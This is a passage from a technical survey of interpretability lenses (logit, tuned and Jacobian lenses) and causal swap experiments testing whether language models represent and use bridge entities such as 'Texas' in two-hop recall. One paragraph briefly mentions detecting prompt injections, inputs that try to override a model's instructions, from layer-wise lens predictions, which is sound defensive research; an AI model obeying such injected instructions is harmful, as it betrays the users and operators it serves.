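The tuned lens found the object less often than the logit lens in every model, with 20 successes out of 56 against 33. More than half of the difference comes from SenseNova-U1, where the object was easiest to read at formatting tokens that close an empty block reserved for written reasoning. The token that follows them is usually easy to predict and unrelated to elephants, so these positions resemble the periods and line breaks in the test on Sonnet 4.5.

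The counts are small, and Braun and colleagues fitted the lenses on only 200 passages, so more training might have changed the results. More training would reduce the loss, but a lower loss does not necessarily improve the elephant's rank.

Braun and colleagues compared all the methods at only one layer per model. There, at the last word of the description ("animal" in the example), the logit lens found the object in 1 of 56 cases and the tuned lens in none. When they passed the same hidden states to the model's own image generator, it drew the right object in 38 cases. The generator may have worked out part of the answer itself from a description stored in the hidden state. Even so, the states contained useful information about the object that the tuned lens did not turn into its name.

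### Reasoning without words

CODI is a method for training language models to reason in a series of internal vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of written steps. It is a good test case because the intermediate results never appear as text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI on calculations that apply a polynomial repeatedly. On two- and three-hop tasks, Liang and Pan could decode all the intermediate values from the latent thoughts, using methods that included the logit lens, so there are real intermediate steps that a lens could detect.

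*Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, applied both lenses to a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. In the main example, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed 8 (the size of the team after the first step) and 16 (the number of people recruited in the second), but never 10, the final answer according to the post. The tuned lens showed 10 in the first, third and fifth of the six latent thoughts.

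This looks like another case of a tuned lens showing the final output instead of the intermediate steps, but the example is flawed because the correct answer to the problem as worded is 24, not 10. If the model answers 10, the tuned lens predicted the model's wrong answer, which it is trained to do. If the model answers something else, it is unclear what the 10 represents. In either case, 8 and 16 are correct steps toward 24, and only the logit lens showed them.

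The results also changed with the translators' training data. The translators that showed 10 were trained on ordinary text tokens from 500 arithmetic problems. Translators fitted to the latent thoughts did worse overall and tended to mirror the final layer. When trained on only the even-numbered thoughts, the lens mostly gave words and line breaks. When trained on the first, third and fifth thoughts, it gave numbers, including 10, but it gave numbers even before the latent reasoning began. When trained on only the third and fifth, it no longer gave 10. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2* also reports that the lens fitted to latent thoughts failed to generalize to other hidden states.

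An average over hidden states depends on which states go into it, so some of this is expected from the derivation. This dependence makes any claim about timing fragile. In the worked example, 10 ranked first only in odd-numbered thoughts. But across the wider set of problems, the final answer was most often in the top ranks at the second and fourth thoughts, which the follow-up post found for cutoffs from the top one to the top ten. The pattern in the example may therefore be specific to that prompt.

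### Targets that mean little

Image patches are an extreme case, because the tuned lens has to match predictions that no one trained the model to make. The models in *LatentLens* learned to write captions, and the training loss covered only the words of the caption, not the next-token predictions at image patches.

*LatentLens* fitted the tuned lens's translators only on image patches, about 1.15 million from 2,000 pictures, to make the comparison fair. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words matched the patch or the rest of the picture. The table shows the average share of patches with at least one matching word.

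| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Most of the patches have recognizable content despite the low scores. When *LatentLens* compared the same hidden states with those of words in real sentences, between 62% and 77% of patches had a fitting description. For OLMo with CLIP, the tuned lens lost most in the late layers, where a translator can also most easily match the final distribution. A better fit to the output may therefore have removed the descriptions of the picture.

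The logit lens has a milder form of the same problem. On one picture, it gave "potato" at a patch showing the printed word "couch", apparently as a completion of "couch potato". A hidden state contains some information about the next word whichever lens one uses, and the tuned lens's training makes that information stronger in the reading.

### When the model settles on its output

The tuned lens is still suited to what it was trained to do, which is predict the model's output. In Sonnet 4.5, it did this best of the three lenses at every depth. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the best of the three for finding how early the output becomes predictable. The documentation for the Tuned Lens software package similarly describes the result as the "best prediction that can be made" from the model's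 intermediate representations.

Belrose and colleagues found that they could detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions, from how the tuned lens's prediction changes from layer to layer, often with close to perfect accuracy. This requires only that the predictions develop differently on normal and malicious inputs, not that the lens show any intermediate concept.

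Balcells and colleagues also used the tuned lens to follow predictions on their random letter strings. At early and middle layers, its readings were closer to the true next-letter probabilities than the model's final output was. They suggest that the model first forms a nearly optimal prediction and that later layers make it slightly less accurate, perhaps by shifting it toward patterns from ordinary text. The averaging in the lens could also explain part of this. If the model's final predictions vary around the true probabilities, their average will usually be closer to those probabilities than a single prediction is, even if no layer contained a better prediction.

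The tuned lens also may not reveal when a model recalls a fact, though it is commonly read that way. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens shows that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests, which may well be right for one-hop prompts. On a two-hop prompt, an early "Austin" shows that the hidden state is enough to predict the answer, but the model may not have looked up the answer yet. The early "Austin" also doesn't show when the model resolved the first hop.

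For two-hop recall, the tuned lens is most useful for tracking the answer. A researcher could use it to find the layer where "Austin" overtakes the capitals of other states, and use a different lens to look for "Texas". Finding "Austin" at an earlier layer than "Texas" would not show that the model made the hops in reverse order or took a shortcut, since the two lenses measure different things.

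## Does a lens calibrated by causal effect find the first hop earlier?

In tests on city prompts, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) typically ranked the bridge entity in its top five 9 to 15 layers before the logit lens did, on the same hidden states of a 34-layer model. Training pushes the tuned lens to show the answer early. The J-lens avoids this because researchers calculate it from the effects of small changes to hidden states instead of training it to predict a word. It has other weaknesses, however, and an attempt to reproduce its advantage on GPT-2 failed.

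### An average of small effects

For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds a matrix J in three steps:

1. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text and choose a token t.
2. Compute how much a tiny change to each entry of that token's hidden state would change each entry of the final hidden states, both at t and at every later token t′.
3. Average the results over tokens and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

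In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over passages, t and t′ ≥ t

A table of derivatives like this is a Jacobian, hence the name of the lens. For Gemma-3-4B-it, J has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns. The readout for a hidden state h is

softmax(W · norm(J h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix I, so that J h = h. The final hidden state at a token is h plus the updates from the layers above, which makes the derivative at that token I plus the derivative of those updates. Up to an overall scale, which the normalization removes, this gives

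J = I + S + F

where S is the average effect of h on later updates to its own token, and F is its total effect on the final hidden states of later tokens. The logit lens keeps I and drops the other two. At the last layer no updates remain, so J = I and the two lenses agree, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also notes.

The identity part can be large. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares lens directions from an open model before training, when its weights were random, and after training. Their cosine similarity was 0.51, but it fell to 0.008 once the identity part was subtracted from both.

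A small example shows what F can add. Suppose that the hidden state at "Dallas" has three entries, (0, 2, 1), and leave out normalization. The output scores are

- the first entry for "Texas",
- minus the first entry for "Florida", and
- the second entry for a comma.

The third entry doesn't affect the next word, but it does affect the computation at later tokens. In ordinary text, raising it by 1 raises the first entry of those tokens' final hidden states by a total of 3. If nothing else changes, J turns (0, 2, 1) into (3, 2, 1).

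| | Texas | Florida | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| J-lens | 3 | −3 | 2 |

The J-lens ranks "Texas" first, while the logit lens doesn't distinguish it from "Florida". A tuned lens would use the third entry only if it happened to be correlated with the next word.

### The next word or a later one

The tuned lens estimates the next word, while the J-lens estimates which words a hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later, across ordinary text. The J-lens suits the bridge entity at "Dallas" better because the model needs that entity a token later.

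Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. He points out that versions of J limited to effects on the same token did only slightly better than the logit lens at finding unspoken intermediates. Most of the J-lens's advantage in those tests therefore came from including effects on later tokens. But the tests counted the best rank at any layer, so they could have missed an advantage in finding intermediates at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the same-token version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers.

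Nanda also argues that derivatives suit this task better than a fitted prediction. A derivative measures only what changes when the representation of Texas gets slightly stronger, whereas a fitted map learns everything that tends to accompany that representation, including words that later layers have yet to compute. Averaging over texts helps too, since a stronger "Texas" may lead to "Austin" in a question about capitals but not in most other texts.

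However, the two approaches are mathematically close. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects J to the best linear readout through a version of Stein's lemma. Under this lemma, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear prediction if hidden states are Gaussian and nothing else affects the output. Neither condition holds in a language model, but the result suggests that the choice of target may matter as much as the use of derivatives.

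The J-lens also has no learned bias vector, so it can't improve its readings by favoring "the" and "of" on every prompt, which is most of what the tuned lens does in Claude Sonnet 4.5's early layers. But it can't correct errors that are the same on every prompt either, so its ranks still need a control entity.

Although J comes from causal effects, these are averages over unrelated text. They don't show that the model uses Texas on the Dallas prompt.

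### The same hidden states, 15 layers apart

Zahedi and colleagues applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4B-it on the 25 U.S. and 30 world prompts that the model answered correctly. For each lens, the table gives the median first layer, out of 34, at which the bridge entity ranked in the top five.

| Token and bridge entity | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| City, U.S. state | 7 | 22 |
| City, country | 15 | 24 |
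| Last token, U.S. state | 23 | 25 |

The model's computation is the same in both columns, but the first hop at a U.S. city appears 15 layers earlier, or 44% of the network, with the J-lens than with the logit lens. With the logit lens, the model seems to identify the state about two thirds of the way up, leaving 12 layers to find the capital. With the J-lens, the state appears only a fifth of the way up.

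The J-lens was not just favoring states in general, since a wrong state never entered either lens's top five at the city token.

Zahedi and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the logit lens shows what the model is about to predict at a token, while the J-lens also shows what that token passes on to later tokens. The gap is smaller at the last token, where the model has to answer, which supports this explanation. The two lenses' directions for the same word also support it, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, but 0.79 at layer 33.

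Two other tests away from the city token also found modest gaps. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied both lenses to the base version of the same Gemma model. At the end of "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. In the second test, Zahedi and colleagues looked for final answers in the hidden states of questions that the model went on to answer step by step. Among the answers that ranked first somewhere in the question, the median layer at which they first did so was 24 for the J-lens and 25 or 26 for the logit lens, depending on the type of question.

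The 15-layer lead could be much smaller under a stricter cutoff than the top five, since the J-lens did not rank "Texas" first at "Dallas" until layer 28.

The order of the two hops was less sensitive to the choice of lens. At the last token, the J-lens showed the state at an earlier layer than the capital on 92% of U.S. prompts, with median layers of 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. The logit lens gave the same order. Most world prompts did not follow this pattern, which may reflect memorized links between cities and capitals.

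### What an early "Texas" dates

The J-lens result does not prove that Gemma has answered "which state contains Dallas?" by layer 7, because a model may look up Texas at "Dallas" whatever the question. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball along with other facts such as Chicago, before the prompt has specified which fact is relevant. A later token then retrieves the relevant one.

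In the Dallas prompt, the words "the state containing" come before the city, so the model could select the state at the "Dallas" token. But the lens would give the same reading if the model had only recalled a well-known fact about Dallas. This ambiguity especially affects the J-lens because it counts effects on later words, such as the state in "Dallas, Texas". American writers add the state to a city's name more routinely than other writers add the country, which may be one reason states appeared eight layers earlier than countries. Applying the lens to "Dallas" in a sentence unrelated to states would help separate recall from selection.

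The layer 7 result is therefore better evidence of when Texas becomes available than of when the model selects it as the answer to the first hop. Swaps at the city token do show that the model later uses the state stored there.

The logit lens's layer 22 may be even less informative about timing. In Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens begins to show useful intermediates of many kinds at about 62% of the model's depth, and layer 22 of Gemma is at 65%. The models differ, but the similar depths suggest that layer 22 could be where the logit lens starts to work, rather than anything specific to the first hop.

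### Noise in the early layers

J-lens readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Either the lens fails there or the hidden states contain little that it could turn into words.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change in the model without using the lens. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly with the blend. From 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The J-lens's output becomes readable at about the same depth, so its early noise is probably not just a fault of the method.

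At layer 7 of Gemma, only 21% of the way through the model, most of the J-lens's top words on the Dallas prompt are formatting tokens or fragments. Place names seem to be an exception. In a separate test, Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1. By contrast, words in antonym and translation prompts still typically ranked about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4.

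Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. J retains the effects a word has consistently across texts, and a word with many meanings has few consistent effects until context makes clear which one is meant. A bridge entity such as Georgia, which is both a state and a country, could therefore appear at a later layer than Texas even if the model identified both at the same layer.

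An early lead for the J-lens can also be noise. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for words that the language model Minerva-7B was suppressing. In the first 35% of the layers, the J-lens found such words on 14 prompts and the logit lens on 12. But only the J-lens found them on six of these prompts, and only the logit lens on four, so neither was reliably better. In later middle layers, the J-lens found suppressed words on four prompts where the logit lens did not, and the reverse never happened.

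A better lens might detect the first hop even earlier. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, computes the derivatives differently so that fewer errors build up between layers. Its lens gives clearer readings in early layers and shows some concepts that the J-lens misses entirely. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so researchers could test whether "Texas" appears earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens.

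### A smaller advantage on other multi-hop prompts

Not all multi-hop tests show a gap as large as the one at Gemma's city tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens recovered only modestly more intermediates than the logit lens on multi-hop prompts, though it recovered substantially more on several other kinds of prompt.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and report the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and typos, but the multi-hop evidence was weak, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. They say their own mistakes or the model's lower ability could plausibly explain the failures. They fitted their lens on only 25 passages, but this is unlikely to be the main problem, because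 in Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens fitted on as few as 10 did better than both other lenses.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

A more negative result comes from the LessWrong post that compared the two lenses on GPT-2. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next word on 60 prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and about equally well at the other (rank 221, compared with 220 for the logit lens).

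This is consistent with the results on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so J has less to correct.

A second measure in the post is harder to dismiss because it concerns later words, which the J-lens is meant to capture. At layer 9 of the smallest model, the J-lens gave the words one to five places ahead log probabilities 8 to 9 natural-log units lower than the logit lens did, a factor of several thousand. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 for the nearest word to 7.3 for the furthest. Many of these words are probably common ones such as "the", which a lens for specific concepts is unlikely to favor. Even so, the result counts against treating the J-lens as a general forecast of what a model will write.

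The fitting procedure explains part of the J-lens's poor performance. Hidden states at the first few tokens of a passage can be unusually large and distort the average. The J-lens's typical early-layer rank was 8,320 when the fit included every position, 1,937 when it skipped the first 16, and 408 when it skipped the first 32. The J-lens still did worse at every layer. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference.

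A coding error is possible but not established. Setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched direct measurements to within one part in a million. These checks would not catch a mistake such as averaging over the wrong layers or positions. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four incorrect attempts at fitting a J-lens, all of which gave plausible results. One attempt used the hidden state before a layer instead of after it, and the resulting lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens.

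The post also reports that keeping only the largest 1% of J's entries gave the J-lens better ranks than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. The improvement came from predicting common tokens, not from reading the hidden state more accurately. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces.

The GPT-2 results don't settle whether the J-lens would find the first hop earlier in that model, because neither measure involved an unspoken bridge entity. They do show that the J-lens's advantage in Gemma may not hold in other models. Before using a J-lens to estimate when the first hop occurs in a new model, a researcher should at least check that it can rank entities named in the prompt.

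## If the bridge entity ranks high, does the model use it?

To test whether a model uses a readable bridge entity, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes to match. In Gemma-3-4B-it, replacing one U.S. state with another at the city token nearly always produces the new state's capital. The same edit at the last token of the prompt rarely does, although "Texas" ranks just as well there. These edits count only if they change the answer, whereas the 2024 gradient test counted any shift in the right direction, however small.

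### Swapping a direction and copying a state

A swap removes one word's direction from a hidden state and adds another's. If h is the hidden state at "Dallas", d_old the direction for "Texas" and d_new the direction for "California", both of length 1, Zahedi and colleagues compute

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

The dot product h · d_old measures how much of the Texas direction the hidden state contains. The second term removes that amount, and the third adds s times as much of the California direction. For example, if the dot product is 3 and the strength s is 4, the swap removes 3 units of Texas and adds 12 of California. The rest of the hidden state stays the same, including whatever marks the city as Dallas.

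For the logit lens, a word's direction is its row of the unembedding matrix. For the J-lens, it is that row multiplied by the layer's matrix J and scaled to length 1. On average, changing the layer's activations in this J-lens direction raises the word's output score the most.

Copying, often called activation patching, replaces the whole hidden state. A researcher runs the model on the same question about Oakland, takes the hidden state at "Oakland" after some layer, and puts it in place of the one at "Dallas" after the same layer. The remaining layers then run as usual. Copying needs no lens and covers every direction, but it can't show which part of the state matters, because the copied state contains information about California, Oakland and anything else the model has computed by then, possibly including Sacramento.

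### Texas at the city token

Zahedi and colleagues edited prompts that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, with a swap strength of 4. The table shows how often the model then gave the capital of the new state or country.

| Swap | U.S. prompts | World prompts |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% (layer 21) | 98% (layer 18) |
| State or country at the city token, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
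| City at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

On the Dallas prompt, the swap at layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The U.S. figure of 92% comes from only 40 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is 82% to 100%. Random edits never produced the new capital.

With J-lens directions, swapping Texas for California worked about as often as copying the whole hidden state from the other prompt, and more often than swapping the city. If the model went straight from Dallas to Austin, we would expect swapping the city to work more often. This is good evidence that it goes through Texas, but it doesn't rule out a direct link as well. At a strength of 4, the swap adds much more of California than it removes of Texas, which could overpower a weaker direct link.

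In 77% of the world prompts, the J-lens showed the capital no later than the country at the last token, which suggested that the model had memorized the answers. But swapping the country changed the answer in 98% of pairs, so the order in which the two words became readable was a poor guide to whether the country affected the answer.

The gap between the lenses shows that a failed swap doesn't necessarily mean the model ignores the bridge entity. Swaps with logit-lens directions had an effect in 38% of U.S. pairs, so someone using only those directions might have concluded that the model usually ignores the state. Both tests used the same model, so the difference must come from the directions.

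Zahedi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each lens reads: adding a logit-lens direction mostly makes the model output the word at the same token, while adding a J-lens direction changes what later tokens receive. In a separate test, they tried to force a chosen answer by adding its direction at the last token. This worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward with the logit-lens direction, but only from layers 22 to 30 with the J-lens direction.

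### The transfer between layers 24 and 25

Copying can also show when the information that determines the answer moves from one token to another. Zahedi and colleagues copied single hidden states from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt:

| State copied | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| City token | Answer changes | No effect |
| Last token | No effect | Answer changes |

Layer 25 takes the states after layer 24 as its input, so its attention seems to move the decisive information from "Dallas" to "is". After that, it is too late to affect the answer by changing the state at "Dallas".

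The J-lens shows "Texas" at the last token, "is", from layer 23, two layers before this transfer. But replacing that token's entire state at layer 23 or 24 doesn't change the answer.

The copying experiment shows that the state at "is" before layer 25 does not determine the answer by itself. It doesn't quite prove that the model doesn't use that state, because the copy leaves "Dallas" untouched, so layer 25 can bring Texas over again and override the copied state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found a strong form of this problem in Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. Each loop tended to rebuild the original content, so an edit had to continue through all the remaining loops to work.

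### Texas at the last token

From layer 25 onward, the hidden state at the last token determines the answer, and on the Dallas prompt "Texas" ranks first at that token in layer 25. But swapping this hidden state produced the new capital in at most 8% of U.S. pairs and 22% of world pairs at any layer. On the Dallas prompt, the swap made the model answer "California" instead of the new capital, "Sacramento".

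Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state stored at the city token and does not use the readable copy at the last token. The answer "California" fits this view, because if the model no longer looks up a capital from the state at this point, adding the California direction can only push it toward saying "California". A strength of 4 may also have been too high for a token where the model is about to answer, since a large edit can make the model output the word itself before any second hop takes place.

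### A poor direction or an unused entity?

A swap can also fail because the lens has the wrong direction for an entity that the model does use. In another experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, the model had to give a word's antonym or French translation. Swapping in a new word using either lens's direction succeeded in at most 7% of pairs, but copying the new word's whole state succeeded in 80% to 88%. The model was clearly using information in that state, but neither lens had a good direction for it.

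The J-lens rank partly predicted these failures. The worse a word's J-lens rank at its own token, the less the swap resembled the change that copying made, with a rank correlation of −0.62. Only one of 100 antonym swaps worked, from "undue" to "rural", which changed the answer to "urban". Both words were readable with the J-lens by layer 18, before the model had moved the information it needed to later tokens. "Comfortable" did not reach the J-lens top five until layer 23, after this transfer.

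Texas is different because the J-lens can read it at the last token. But the direction for a readable word may still be inaccurate. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda argues that such errors probably matter more for edits than for readings. An edit with an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept and adds whatever else the direction contains.

For the last token, copying answers the objection only up to layer 24. A copy replaces every direction in the state, including any that the lens has missed, and it still has no effect there. From layer 25, the copy changes the answer and the swap doesn't, which leaves two possibilities:

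- The state at "is" already contains the capital or something that leads directly to it, so the copy works by bringing in Sacramento.
- The model still uses the state's identity at "is", but along a direction that the J-lens doesn't find.

The J-lens typically doesn't show the capital at this token until layer 27, but this is weak evidence for the second explanation. The lens can miss the direction the model uses for Texas, so it could also miss an early form of Austin. Copying only the part of the hidden state that differs between two cities in the same U.S. state, and then the part that differs between two U.S. states, could help separate these explanations.

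Editing more than one direction could also help. Wang and Reid report a case where removing one direction had no effect but removing ten did. A model may store the same information in several directions, so a swap that changes only one could leave the others to support the original answer.

### Successful edits that mislead

A successful swap is usually stronger evidence than a failed one, but it can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an edit along one direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

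For example, suppose hidden states have three entries, and later layers compute a score by doubling the second entry and adding the third. A positive score gives "Austin", and a negative one gives "Sacramento".

| | Hidden state | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas prompt | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Austin |
| California prompt, or whole state copied | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Sacramento |
| Texas prompt, edited along (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | Sacramento |

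The first entry differs between the two states, but later layers don't use it. The second entry would affect the answer, but it is always zero on real prompts. Only the third entry both distinguishes the states and affects the answer on real prompts. The edit replaces the Texas state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with California's. This changes the second entry from 0 to −1 and produces "Sacramento", even though the third entry still represents Texas.

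Comparing an edit with a copy of the whole state can expose some of these cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that a direction trained to have a large effect can change the output more than copying the whole state does. An effect larger than the copy's is suspicious because the copy already includes everything the model computed on the other prompt. In Gemma, the J-lens swap at the city token roughly matched the copy. This is reassuring but not proof, since the misleading edit in the example matches the copy exactly.

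### Swaps in larger models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a similar swap on three Claude models. The swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens directions in the hidden state at every token of the prompt, so it can show that a model uses the bridge entity somewhere, but not at which token.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The new entity's answer became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

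These swaps could have worked without any second hop if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly at different ranges of layers. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the bridge swap had worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at about the same depth.

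Nanda, Blank and Bhatia got a different result when they repeated the multi-hop test in Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the bridge entity. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and had answers closely related to the bridge entities. On a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, the model might represent Paris as roughly France plus a direction for "capital city". It could then reach Paris by adding a general sense of Frenchness to the request for a capital, without first identifying France and looking up its capital. Swapping France for another country would change the answer whichever method the model used.

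A further experiment by Gurnee and colleagues addresses the quality of the directions. They built a direction for each bridge entity without using a lens. To do this, they averaged hidden states over varied prompts that imply the entity, such as China, and subtracted the average over all the entities. They then split each direction into a part made from up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part explained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but it had most of the effect on 90 two-hop prompts:

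| What was swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The entities' own J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-lens part of the averaged directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the J-lens directions. If the J-lens usually had the wrong directions for bridge entities, the remainder should have had a larger effect of its own. About 40% of the swaps still failed, and this experiment doesn't show why. The model may have taken a direct route to the answer on those prompts or represented the entity in a way neither method captured.

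Readability did help predict which swaps would work. In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped entities that the prompt names, such as France in "the capital of France is", across 16 kinds of question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred where the original entity's J-lens direction was weak in the hidden state. Countries had the strongest directions and number words some of the weakest. The correlation arises partly because swapping out a weak direction changes the state less.

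### Removing a direction

A simpler test removes the bridge entity's direction and measures how much the model's output changes. On multi-hop prompts, removing J-lens directions changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, measured by KL divergence. On all three Claude models, swaps with J-lens directions also produced the new answer substantially more often than swaps with either other lens.

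The ablation result is weaker evidence than the swaps. The J-lens derives its directions from their average effect on later outputs, so we would partly expect ablating them to have a large effect. Ablation could also change the output through general disruption. A successful swap has to produce one particular answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token of a prompt, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output words so that the edit would not directly delete the answer. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from almost perfect to near zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment barely changed. Two-hop recall therefore depends more than many other tasks do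 on the kind of content the J-lens can read, although this test doesn't isolate the bridge entity.

### Readable in four tasks, used in two

Whether a readable word matters can also depend on what the model has to do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model did one of four tasks:

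| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | A famous author changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Still detects an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the name of the language was readable about equally often in all four tasks. When the name was swapped, the answers changed to match on nearly every trial of the first two tasks but hardly changed in the other two. A lens reading therefore would not have shown whether the name affected the answer.

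The model must have used some information about Spanish to continue in Spanish, but it could get this from the Spanish words themselves, without the label "Spanish". A failed swap here therefore shows only that the task didn't depend on the label.

Two-hop questions resemble the second task because the model has to combine an unstated concept with what the question asks about it. But a model that links Dallas directly to Austin could represent Texas without using it, just as it represents "Spanish" while continuing a Spanish passage.

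### Training a model to make the bridge readable

If models answered two-hop questions whenever the bridge entity was readable, training them to make it readable should improve their answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained the model on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop questions. They used the other 243 to test whether the model could combine facts on its own. The model learned the individual facts perfectly but did no better than chance on the new two-hop questions when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

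They then added a second goal to the training. At the last token of the description, after layer 10 of 32, the logit lens had to give the bridge entity a high probability. The total loss was

L = L_answer + 0.01 · L_lens

where L_answer is the ordinary language-modeling loss and L_lens is the entity recall score from the 2024 study (a log-probability) with its sign reversed.

Two-hop accuracy did not improve, but the experiment could not show whether a readable bridge entity would have helped, because the entity was still unreadable on the new questions. L_lens fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the new ones, at around 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%. The model had apparently memorized which name to make readable for each training question.

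The added objective also did not reward the model for using the bridge entity in a second lookup. Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest rewarding a representation for its effect on the final answer, but that effect would be hard to compute in large training runs.

They also offer a possible reason why a readable entity might go unused. A model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns "Russ is married to Hay", but to take Hay as an input when it learns "Hay was born in Showing". The representation that makes the model say "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up where Hay was born.

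*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. It copies the hidden state produced by the first hop to the position the bridge entity's token would occupy in a one-hop prompt. If the hidden state were interchangeable with the token, the model should complete the second hop, but it failed completely on combinations unlike those in its training data. To fix this, the paper adds training examples in which the model reads an entity and repeats it, so that it learns to connect the two.

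This mismatch could also explain the result at the last token of the Dallas prompt, where the swap produced "California" instead of "Sacramento". A lens scores words as possible outputs, so it may rank "Texas" highly when the model represents it in a form suited to outputting "Texas" but not to finding the capital.

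## If the bridge entity ranks low or appears late, has the first hop failed?

A low or late rank does not necessarily mean that the first hop has failed. Shi found that the logit lens almost never showed the author on questions such as "The person who wrote *Ubik* died in", yet Qwen2.5-7B answered about 200 of these questions correctly.

A poor rank has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different experiment:

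| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not recall the fact | Ask for the first hop on its own | A wrong answer |
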